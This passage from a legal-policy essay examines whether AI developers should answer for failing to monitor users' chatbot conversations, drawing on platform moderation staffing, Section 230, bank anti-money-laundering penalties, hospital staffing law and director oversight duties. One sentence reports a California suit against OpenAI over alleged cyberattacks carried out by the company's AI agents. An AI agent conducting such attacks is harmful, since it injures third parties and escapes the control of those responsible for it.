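| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Over the same period, X's median response time to user reports rose by 20 percent for public posts and 75 percent for private messages. The contractors who read most of the reports had the smallest share of their jobs cut, which may be why the delays on public posts were not worse. X lost four-fifths of the engineers who built and maintained its safety software. Losing them would probably harm detection more than review, but response times do not measure detection.

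Daniel Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 percent higher in the months after Musk bought the platform than before. They could not attribute the increase to the staff cuts alone. X had also loosened some of its rules and restored many accounts that Twitter had banned, including 194 Australian accounts banned for hateful conduct.

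Regulators in Australia and Europe have found it easier to punish X for hiding or misdescribing what it does than for doing too little, and none of its main penalties so far has been for having too few staff. In October 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about how it dealt with child abuse material. X argued that it did not have to answer because the regulator had sent the questions to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed after a merger. A federal judge rejected that argument in 2024, as did an appeals court in 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers.

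### Moderators per million users

Outside Europe, companies seldom reveal how many moderators they have for each language. According to NZ Herald, Meta has consistently refused to give the number for countries where English isn't the main language. A widely repeated figure for Ethiopia, five people for seven million users, comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*. It counts only people who worked for two partner organizations, PesaCheck and AFP Fact Check, and leaves out Meta's own reviewers in Nairobi.

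The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to list their moderators by official EU language. In the first reports, from autumn 2023, YouTube listed 16,974 moderators, TikTok 6,125, and X 2,294, only one of whom worked in Dutch. By the following spring, X had cut its moderation team by almost 20 percent and its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven, according to the European Commission.

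The table compares Facebook's figures for Myanmar with those from TikTok's first report. Each TikTok ratio is the number of moderators for a language divided by the number of monthly users in the country where most of that language's European speakers live.

| Service and language | Date | Moderators | Users | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Burmese | August 2018 | 60 | 18 million | 3.3 |
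| Facebook, Burmese | November 2018 | 99 | 18 million | 5.5 |
| TikTok, Italian | September 2023 | 439 | 19.7 million | 22 |
| TikTok, Spanish | September 2023 | 468 | 18.3 million | 26 |
| TikTok, French | September 2023 | 687 | 21.4 million | 32 |
| TikTok, German | September 2023 | 869 | 20.9 million | 42 |

TikTok had nearly twice as many moderators per user for German as for Italian, and at least four times as many for any of these languages as Facebook had for Burmese at the end of 2018. A plaintiff could cite the gap between the two companies to argue that Meta could afford more moderators. Meta might reply, with some justification, that the comparison is unfair. TikTok's moderators watch videos, which can take longer than reading posts. Its German-speaking moderators also cover Austria, and those who speak Spanish or French may handle posts from other continents. Companies can count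 bilingual moderators twice or part-time workers as full-time. A platform with better software also needs fewer moderators to get the same result.

Fluency is not enough for the hardest cases, either. *Social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content during Tigray war*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarizes a study in which seven experts spent four months labeling 340 posts from the war. Between them, the experts were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. A moderator with seconds to decide can't work that way. A count of Amharic-speaking moderators also would not show how many of them recognize a coded threat.

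Companies also used different formats for their European reports before the EU introduced standard templates. The reports must indicate how accurate a company's automated tools are, but an error rate based on successful appeals would leave out threats that stayed online, just as Anthropic's appeal figures leave out harmful conversations that nobody noticed. In January 2025, Meta said that one or two of every 10 removals might have been mistakes.

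### Replacing moderators with software

Meta announced that estimate along with a decision to stop searching automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company would catch "less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent posts. A few months later, Meta reported that its moderation mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and violent content on Facebook had become slightly more common. The added harm looks fairly small next to the drop in mistakes, but Meta measured both itself.

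Some platforms are also replacing human moderators with AI. In 2025, TikTok moved to close much of its trust and safety work in Berlin and put hundreds of similar jobs in Britain at risk, while relying more on AI. It said that software already removed more than 85 percent of the content it took down for breaking its rules. In March 2026, Meta said it would depend less on outside moderation firms as it introduced more capable AI systems. Meta said that in early tests these systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60 percent fewer errors.

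There is less evidence from the places where moderation has failed worst. Chala (2026), who studied AI detection of hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, notes that most research on AI moderation covers Western languages and settings. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 Amharic advertisements containing explicit calls for violence, and Facebook approved all of them. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* describes a test in which Facebook's systems deleted only half of the hate speech they should have acted on, though that is far more than two reviewers could have managed in 2015.

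Software can also move a backlog from a platform to the police, since a company that drops human review may save money but leave detectives with more work per report. At the New Mexico trial, a child abuse investigator testified that many of the tips his unit got from Meta were useless. Police may also need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images and reported them without any employee looking. The Ninth Circuit held that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening them.

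### When the company's own system writes the words

An AI company may not get the protection that Facebook had in the Rohingya case. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, and a company loses the protection if it helped create or develop the harmful part. The Ninth Circuit stressed that Facebook gave its users something like "blank text boxes" and did not tell them what to write. A chatbot also has a blank box, but the company's model writes the reply. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output would not be protected if it goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

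A company could answer that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user asked for the reply. That might work where a chatbot quotes a defamatory web page nearly word for word. It is much less convincing where the model composes new advice for a particular person over several weeks. Arguing that the replies are someone else's words would also sit badly with OpenAI's defense in the Tumbler Ridge cases, that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes. The more a company presents the output as its own expression, the more it looks like the speaker. (Judge Nelson points out that these are separate legal questions, so a court could in principle accept both arguments.)

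Section 230 could still matter when the complaint is about what a user typed. The text came from someone other than the company, and a duty to read users' threats looks like a duty to monitor their content. But the company does not publish a private prompt, and calling the police does not require it to remove any content. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue a modeling website for not warning her about two men. She alleged that the company knew they were using the site to find rape victims. The court held that a duty to warn did not treat the website as a publisher. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could rely on that case because OpenAI's staff had already read the attacker's conversations, but it would help less in a case where nobody had read the threat.

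Platforms and chatbots also differ in who can notice a failure. Facebook posts are often public, so Meareg could find and report the threat against his father, and journalists could count hateful posts in Myanmar. Almost nobody except the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, and a user who is planning violence won't report it. An AI company therefore can't rely on outsiders to flag conversations the way Facebook relied on them to flag posts. It also can't use audience size to decide what to review first. A platform with too few moderators can start with the posts that are spreading fastest, but every private conversation has an audience of one, so the most dangerous may look no more urgent than the rest.

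AI companies have a clear advantage over Facebook because they can run a chatbot's reply through a classifier before the user sees it, whereas Facebook normally published a post first and checked it afterward. Language should also be less of an obstacle. Facebook sold advertising in countries whose languages its software could not process, but a model that writes fluent Burmese can probably be trained to recognize a threat in Burmese. If an AI company offers its chatbot in a language but does not screen conversations in it, the company will find it harder than Facebook did to argue that it lacked the means.

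## How does the law treat too little monitoring in banks, hospitals and boardrooms?

American authorities have punished two large banks for having too few people to check suspicious transactions. The Bank Secrecy Act, a federal law against money laundering, requires banks to watch for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more and report them to the Treasury. Banks do this much as AI companies monitor conversations, with software that raises alerts and investigators who read them and decide whether to file a report.

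### U.S. Bank's limit on alerts

U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, matched the number of alerts to the number of investigators. The details come from a statement of facts its parent company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2018. Each month, one of the bank's monitoring tools scored transactions by how unusual they were, and the bank reviewed a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped the alerts from the six busiest of its 22 other rules. In June 2013, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, though some may have been counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

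For much of this period, the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls warned the chief compliance officer that reports of suspicious activity were on course to be 47 percent higher than in 2007, while staff had grown by only 15.6 percent and were "stretched dangerously thin." He got no answer and sent a similar memo the following April. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

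The bank also knew roughly what it was missing, because it sampled alerts just below its cutoffs, much as an AI company could sample conversations that its software didn't flag. In November 2011, an employee said that 30 to 80 percent of the sampled alerts, depending on the rule, had led to a report. The bank stopped the sampling five months later, mainly because it lacked the staff to act on the results. The employee who kept the minutes knew that the bank's regulator might read them, and recorded a different reason. When a new officer ordered an end to the fixed monthly number of alerts, the bank replaced it with a score threshold that produced about 500 a month.

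After the regulator intervened, the bank reanalyzed six months of transactions for each of its main failings. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million. Only about one in 11 of these alerts led to a report, so investigating most of them would have turned up nothing to report. By 2018, the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

Prosecutors charged the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, with two felonies, willfully failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering and willfully failing to report suspicious activity. They agreed to drop the charges after two years if the company kept to its deferred prosecution agreement (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). The penalties from all agencies came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S.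 Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) explained its part of the penalty in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, "willful" includes reckless disregard, and FinCEN had already told banks that it considered it reckless to cap alerts based on staffing.

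In March 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-U.S. Bank Executive Fined For Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*, 2020). According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, the country's tenth largest, knew about the U.S. Bank case. An executive told a TD committee that the bank compared its processes with such cases to make sure nothing similar was happening. Yet by early 2018, TD had effectively stopped the same kind of testing, and over the next five years it tested only one of its roughly 40 monitoring rules. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD accepted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024.

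TD Bank's largest failure was in detection. From January 1, 2018 to April 12, 2024, its software did not check 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, some of them risky. These made up 92 percent of the bank's transactions by number and 74 percent by value. The bank had excluded domestic electronic transfers and most checks from monitoring since about 2011.

Even transactions that went through the software sometimes got no useful check. In 2020, TD added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two existing rules that raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited customers' Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days. An official who looked only at coverage would have counted these payments as monitored.

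Review and response failed too, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). In 2018, TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. Until about the summer of 2019, one employee handled all requests to close retail customers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers received more than $5 billion while staff requests to close their accounts were pending. TD neither admits nor denies FinCEN's findings, except those it accepted in its plea.

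From 2017 to 2019, TD Bank's assets grew much faster than its spending on anti-money-laundering controls, which stayed roughly flat under a policy executives called a "flat cost paradigm." The bank spent less on its US controls in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 percent. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

TD agreed to pay the Justice Department a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion and forfeit another $452.4 million, and FinCEN imposed a civil penalty of $1.3 billion (ABA Banking Journal (2024)). The total was more than $3 billion after the agencies credited some payments against others.

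The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further and capped TD's growth. Under the order described in the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024), TD's US banks can't hold more assets than they had on September 30, 2024. If TD misses its deadlines for fixing the problems, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7 percent, and by up to 7 percent more for each further year of delay. TD also needs approval to open new branches and to offer new products, at least those that carry a significant risk of money laundering.

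The OCC froze TD at its existing size, $434 billion, until the bank's monitoring catches up. This spared the OCC from choosing the right size for the company, which a negligence court would struggle to do. TD then cut its US assets by $48 billion, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*, and spent $507 million on repairs to its anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. The cap was still in force in 2026.

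### Penalties without an injured claimant

The offense was failing to maintain an adequate program and to file the required reports, so the government did not have to show that either bank's understaffing had injured a particular person. It could count alerts, investigators and missing reports from the banks' own records, which an examiner could demand to see at any time.

Crime victims may still receive some of the money. Prosecutors planned to recommend that U.S. Bank's forfeited funds go to people cheated by Scott Tucker, a payday lender whose companies' revenue had mostly flowed through his accounts at the bank. But they would not have to prove that the bank owed them a duty or that a report by the bank would have prevented their losses.

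Victims who sue a bank for negligent monitoring usually lose. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a man had sent money to an account that a fraudster had opened under the name of a well-known brokerage. A federal appeals court held that the bank owed him no duty of care because he wasn't its customer. Courts also don't let private plaintiffs sue under the Bank Secrecy Act. Investors in a Florida Ponzi scheme did win $67 million from TD Bank in *Coquina Investments v. TD Bank*, but they won by persuading the jury that the bank had knowingly helped the fraudster, rather than that it had monitored too little.

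The two banks' conduct was also worse than ordinary carelessness. U.S. Bank hid its caps from its regulator, and TD left known gaps open for years. For negligence, the Bank Secrecy Act sets a penalty of only $500 a violation, before adjustment for inflation, with up to $50,000 more for a pattern of negligent violations. A bank that honestly underestimated how many investigators it needed would risk a much smaller penalty.

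According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on November 16 after alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents. The state alleged that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

### Nurses per patient

The Bank Secrecy Act requires adequate staff without specifying a number, but California limits how many patients each hospital nurse can have. A 1999 statute required the state's health department to set the limits, which took effect in 2004 and later became stricter. A nurse can now have no more than two patients in intensive care, four in an emergency department and five on a general medical or surgical ward. Hospitals must meet the limits at all times, even during breaks, and must add nurses when patients are sicker than usual. Since 2020, the state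 has been able to fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one.

An inspector can check compliance by counting nurses and patients, but it is harder to establish whether the limits save lives. In 2010, the nursing researcher Linda Aiken and colleagues published a comparison of California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, using hospital records and a survey of 22,336 nurses. California nurses cared for one fewer patient on average than nurses in the other two states, and two fewer on medical and surgical wards. The researchers estimated that with California's staffing, New Jersey would have had 13.9 percent fewer deaths among surgical patients and Pennsylvania 10.6 percent fewer. But the study compared the states at one point in time, so other differences between their hospitals could explain part of the estimated difference in deaths.

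A 2012 study by the economist Andrew Cook and colleagues used a stronger design. It compared changes at California hospitals that had already met the limits before the law with changes at those that hadn't. Staffing improved at the hospitals that had fallen short, but patient safety there, on measures such as pressure sores, did not improve relative to the other hospitals.

The best evidence for limiting the number of patients per nurse comes from Queensland, Australia, which in 2016 set a limit of four during the day and seven at night on many wards. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals that had to comply with 28 that didn't, before the change and two years after it. The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11 percent in the first group and did not change significantly in the second. The government had chosen the hospitals, so this wasn't a randomized trial.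 The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost.

A fixed ratio could still be the wrong way to get more nurses where patients need them. In 2011, Jack Needleman and colleagues examined almost 198,000 admissions to one large American hospital, which set a staffing target for each shift according to its patients' needs. A patient's risk of death rose by about 2 percent with each shift that fell at least eight nursing hours short of the target. Because all the patients were in the same hospital, differences between hospitals can't explain the result. It supports judging staffing levels against the current workload at least as much as it supports a fixed ratio.

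### Understaffing suits without a ratio

Even without a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio, patients can sue a hospital for having too few nurses, but they have to connect the shortage to their injury. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player broke his leg and was given a cast that was too tight. His toes turned dark and cold, and surgeons eventually had to amputate part of the leg. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could fault the hospital for not having enough trained nurses to recognize the problem and report it. The jury could consider state regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of reasonable care, but none was conclusive.

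Courts also look at how a hospital used the nurses it had. In *Horton v. Niagara Falls Memorial Medical Center* (1976), a New York hospital knew that a patient was confused and had already gone out on a balcony. His wife asked staff to watch him for the 10 or 15 minutes it would take a relative to get there. They said they couldn't spare anyone, and he fell before the relative arrived. The court upheld a verdict against the hospital because someone already on duty could have stayed with him. A hospital that is short of staff can therefore still be liable for neglecting its most urgent case.

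Juries can award large sums when the harm is plain. After a 93-year-old woman in an Arkansas nursing home died malnourished and dehydrated, jurors who heard evidence of understaffing awarded her family $78.4 million. In *Advocat v. Sauer* (2003), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the home's liability but reduced the award to $26.4 million.

A numerical standard lets plaintiffs avoid much of this argument. California required nursing homes to provide 3.2 hours of nursing a day per resident, and another statute let residents claim up to $500 for violations of their rights. In 2010, a California jury awarded residents of 22 homes run by Skilled Healthcare about $670 million, mostly by multiplying $500 by the number of days each resident had spent in an understaffed home. The residents did not have to prove that understaffing had caused anyone to fall or become ill. The company settled for about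 $63 million.

Such damages can easily be too large or too small. In *Jarman v. HCR ManorCare* (2020), the California Supreme Court interpreted the limit as $500 per lawsuit, which made most claims hardly worth bringing. The legislature then changed the law to allow $500 per violation.

### The federal nursing-home rule

In May 2024, the Biden administration set a national minimum for staffing in nursing homes that receive Medicare or Medicaid money. It required at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse on site at all times. Homes had three to five years to comply with most of the requirements, depending on their location. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that the minimum would save about 13,000 lives a year.

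The government estimated that the staffing rule would cost $43 billion over 10 years. KFF, a health research group, estimated that only 19 percent of nursing homes already met the hourly minimums. Operators argued that they couldn't find enough nurses, especially in rural areas, and that some homes would have to close or turn people away. The minimum was the same for every home, however frail its residents, and a home could meet it partly by replacing licensed practical nurses with aides. A study commissioned by the government found no staffing level at which quality clearly jumped.

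In April 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule's main requirements. The judge held that the agency couldn't substitute its own numbers for the standard Congress had set, which was a registered nurse for eight hours a day and otherwise enough staff to meet residents' needs. A judge in Iowa reached the same result in June. In July, Congress barred enforcement until late 2034, and in December the administration repealed the requirements.

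These events are good evidence that a uniform ratio is expensive and politically fragile. They are only weak evidence that it wouldn't have helped residents, because the judges ruled only on the agency's authority. California's hospital limits had a firmer legal basis because the legislature had ordered the health department to write them. An agency that set a ratio of reviewers to chatbot users without such authority could expect a similar challenge.

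### What directors must do

Corporate directors have a duty to monitor their companies, but it doesn't require any particular number of staff. The duty comes mainly from the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In *In re Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to them. He wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and that such a claim was perhaps the hardest in corporate law to win.

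The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), another case about money laundering. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court said directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it. AmSouth's directors had set up a reasonable program and received reports on it, so the shareholders lost, even though the program had failed.

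The duty became easier to enforce with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, listeria in products from Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream, killed three people. The company had to recall all its products and lay off much of its workforce. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard them. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. The court let the case proceed because the directors appeared to have made no effort to monitor a "mission critical" risk, and managers' dealings with food inspectors did not make up for that.

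A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss safety. Directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity and legal problem. The judge allowed the claim to proceed that they had failed to set up a reporting system and had then ignored a warning. Neither ruling found the directors liable, because both came before trial. The cases then settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million.

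The Boeing money came from the directors' insurers and went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families. In this kind of suit, shareholders sue on behalf of the company for the damage the directors did to it, such as lost sales, fines and legal costs. A person attacked by a chatbot user could sue this way only if they owned shares in the developer, and any payment would still go to the developer. The duty might still protect the public indirectly, by giving directors a reason to ask about safety.

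Directors' duty to monitor is also much harder to breach than the ordinary duty of care. A shareholder has to show bad faith, partly because Delaware lets companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Directors who honestly tried to run a monitoring system will usually satisfy the duty, even if the system was poor.

Shareholders' claims against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing avoided dismissal partly because each company had one obvious central danger. Shareholders can also demand a company's board records, and in both cases those records showed little discussion of that danger. Delaware judges are less willing to second-guess directors about ordinary business risks. In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had missed the danger of subprime mortgages.

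Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business, so their directors already owe this duty. Blycha and colleagues cite *Caremark* and *Marchand*, along with Australian law, to argue that directors should also know about AI agents that employees use without approval. Harmful use of a company's only major product looks more like the listeria contamination in *Marchand* than a bad mortgage investment. But a board that received regular reports on a backlog of flags, and decided in good faith to spend money elsewhere, would probably not be liable to shareholders unless it knew that the backlog was illegal.

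## Would liability lead companies to monitor more, or to look away?

U.S. Bank stopped sampling the alerts below its cutoffs because it lacked the staff to deal with the results. An AI company could also have a legal reason to avoid sampling. If its researchers discover that its software misses 2,000 harmful conversations a day, the company must fix the problem or explain to a jury why it didn't. If they never look, lawyers for a future victim will have less evidence to use against the company.

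Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main defects of tort law as a way to govern AI. A company that investigates its risks can cite the investigation as proof of care. But the findings may help a plaintiff show that the product caused an injury and that the company knew about the danger. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant. Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods have the same incentive not to investigate, but federal agencies can make them test their products or report hazards. AI developers face weaker rules. California and New York require large developers to have written plans for preventing catastrophes, but that requirement doesn't cover the suicide of a single user.

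Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw in a company's monitoring leads to 20 injuries a year, each causing $2 million in harm. A $15 million repair would prevent 15 of them, and looking for the flaw costs almost nothing. Victims win 10 percent of their cases if the company didn't know about the flaw or has repaired it, and 80 percent if it knew and did nothing.

| What the company does | Harm to victims | Damages it expects to pay | Cost of repair | Company's total cost |
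|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $40 million | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Looks and repairs | $10 million | $1 million | $15 million | $16 million |
| Looks and does nothing | $40 million | $32 million | $0 | $32 million |

The repair costs $15 million and prevents $30 million of harm, so reasonable care would require it. Yet the company saves $12 million by not looking. Looking and repairing would be cheaper if victims won more than 40 percent of their cases against a company that had not looked.

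*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that some companies bury the findings of investigations so that nobody can use them to prove negligence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this for nuclear operators. Both accounts could be right, since records help a company that acted on what it found and hurt one that didn't.

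Two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published estimates of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis. The threat of liability evidently didn't stop it from looking for these signs, though bad publicity may have been a stronger motive than the lawsuit.

### Making ignorance expensive

Courts can give companies less reason to stay ignorant by treating avoidable ignorance as a fault. Negligence law already considers what a company should have known, and Lange would treat the failure to monitor as a breach. But a victim must still prove what monitoring would have found, and a company that never monitored has no record of it.

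The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites. A man and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened, so their family could not show that a lifeguard would have saved them. The court required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. An AI company that carelessly failed to monitor could likewise have to prove that monitoring would have made no difference. But a court would first have to decide that the company was careless not to monitor, whereas in *Haft* a statute required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a warning sign.

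Ramakrishnan also proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a model's behavior alone when the model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Victims would then depend less on the company's records. The proposal would not help victims when the model behaved properly and their only complaint is that nobody read the user's threats.

Lawmakers could instead protect candid analyses of mistakes. Under a federal law passed in 2005, hospitals can send such analyses to outside safety organizations. Patients generally can't use them in court, but can still use their medical records. A similar law for AI companies could protect a study of why software missed a threat, while leaving flags, conversations and staffing figures available to plaintiffs.

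A memo like the U.S. Bank officer's warning about understaffing is the hard case, because it analyzes a safety problem but is also the best evidence that the bank knew about the shortage. If the law protected such memos unconditionally, a company could discover a shortage, do nothing and hide the warning. Lawmakers could avoid this by withdrawing the protection from companies that don't act on their findings within a fixed time.

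*Underwriting the Agent Economy* favors mandatory disclosure and a government database to which companies could report incidents anonymously. One company's findings could help its competitors avoid the same failure, but those competitors wouldn't pay for them. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability alone is a poor way to provide such public goods. But requiring companies to report what they know could give them even more reason not to look for incidents. To work, the rule would also have to require them to look, perhaps by sampling conversations that their software didn't flag.

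Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that a legislature could add. A developer that lost a suit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for not hiring such investigators. But a company pays these penalties only if it loses a suit, and it is less likely to lose if it doesn't know about the harm.

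Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants regulation that applies before anyone is hurt. Developers would have a legal duty to investigate and reduce their risks, and officials or independent experts would have the power to check that they did. He argues that this is urgent because the companies employ so many of the people who understand the newest systems. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge.

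Regulation can fail in the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, which found that its governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" behind formal compliance. Japan already had nuclear regulators, and had made plant operators strictly liable for accidents decades earlier. This is a good reason to let inspectors examine an AI company's monitoring directly instead of relying on its paperwork.

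### False alarms

More monitoring would also hurt some people. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is a real threat to others, and that a check is 99 percent accurate both ways: it flags 99 percent of the real threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would probably catch the one real threat, but it would also flag 1 percent of the other 99,999, or about 1,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

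(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000.

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each went through this check once, it would catch 11,880 real threats, miss 120 and flag about 12 million innocent people. If OpenAI referred everyone flagged to the police and each report took an hour, the reports would occupy 6,000 officers full-time for a year. Officers would question, search or detain people who had done nothing wrong. If one visit in 10,000 ended in a serious injury, about 1,200 innocent people would be seriously injured.

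Human review before any referral would help a great deal. If reviewers were also 99 percent accurate, and their mistakes were independent of the software's, they would pass on about 120,000 innocent people and 11,760 real threats, or about 10 innocent people for each real threat. A third independent check would leave only about 1,200 innocent people. In practice, though, every check may make the same mistake about a conversation, such as one containing a crime novelist's draft.

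False alarms are a good reason to set a high threshold for calling the police, but not to leave flags unread, because reviewers can clear innocent people before an officer gets involved.

### Privacy and sensitive conversations

To clear 12 million innocent people, however, reviewers would have to read their private conversations. At five minutes a person, 500 reviewers could finish in a year, and paying them $100,000 each would cost $50 million, which might be affordable. The loss of privacy is probably the greater harm, since users may have written about an illness, an affair or a crime committed against them. Lange acknowledges that a duty to know also gives a developer power over its users, because it has to observe them more closely to detect what they can't.

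People may also stop discussing sensitive subjects if they think someone is watching. A 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell significantly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. The study is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because it concerned government surveillance of reading. Company monitoring of conversations could have a weaker effect, because users may trust the company more than the government, or a stronger one, because a conversation reveals more than a visit to an encyclopedia.

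Hiding suicidal thoughts from the model could be dangerous. If fear of a police visit led a tenth of the estimated 1.8 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning to do this, 180,000 people a week would miss the model's advice to call a helpline. Whether that loss outweighs the benefit of monitoring depends on how well the model responds to suicidal users. If it responds as Adam Raine's parents allege, some users would be safer not confiding in it.

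A company can reduce these drawbacks by making its monitoring only as intrusive as the danger requires. It can look for harmful patterns in summaries that omit users' names, and let software offer a user a helpline number without telling any employee. Reviewers would need to identify a user only when the danger was serious enough to justify intervening.

### Ways around a monitoring duty

If the law required companies to monitor whatever they could see, some might arrange to see less. The most complete way to do this is to publish a model's weights. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a criminal who uses a model for a cyberattack. If the developer hosts the model, its logs may record what the criminal did. If the criminal runs a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk, even though it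 is the riskier kind of release.

Under negligence, a jury could still find that publishing the weights was careless, which gives the developer a reason to hold back. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability removes this deterrent, because the developer's reasons for publishing no longer matter. But developers may have good reasons to publish. Published weights let outsiders study a model, let users keep their data on their own machines, and can keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

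A company can promise not to retain conversations, which leaves little for human reviewers to read. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to insist on this. But if a company starts deleting everyone's conversations after users begin to report injuries, a court might reasonably be suspicious. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve the relevant evidence.

Encryption is harder to use with a chatbot than with a messaging app, because the model has to process the words. But a company can decrypt and process them inside sealed hardware that its own staff can't inspect. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. This design rules out ordinary human review, but a classifier could still run inside the sealed system and block a dangerous reply without revealing the conversation to anyone.

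Lange would judge these designs by the company's motive. But companies often want both to protect privacy and to avoid knowing about harm, and a lawyer can make sure the written reasons mention only privacy. A court should therefore also consider how the company behaves. A company that keeps conversations to train its models or sell advertising can't easily claim that privacy prevents it from looking for users in danger. Privacy also doesn't explain why a company would leave classifiers out of a sealed system. Lange doesn't apply his account to published weights that users run themselves, so a court would have to judge the decision to publish them by the ordinary rules of negligence.

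### Strict liability as the alternative

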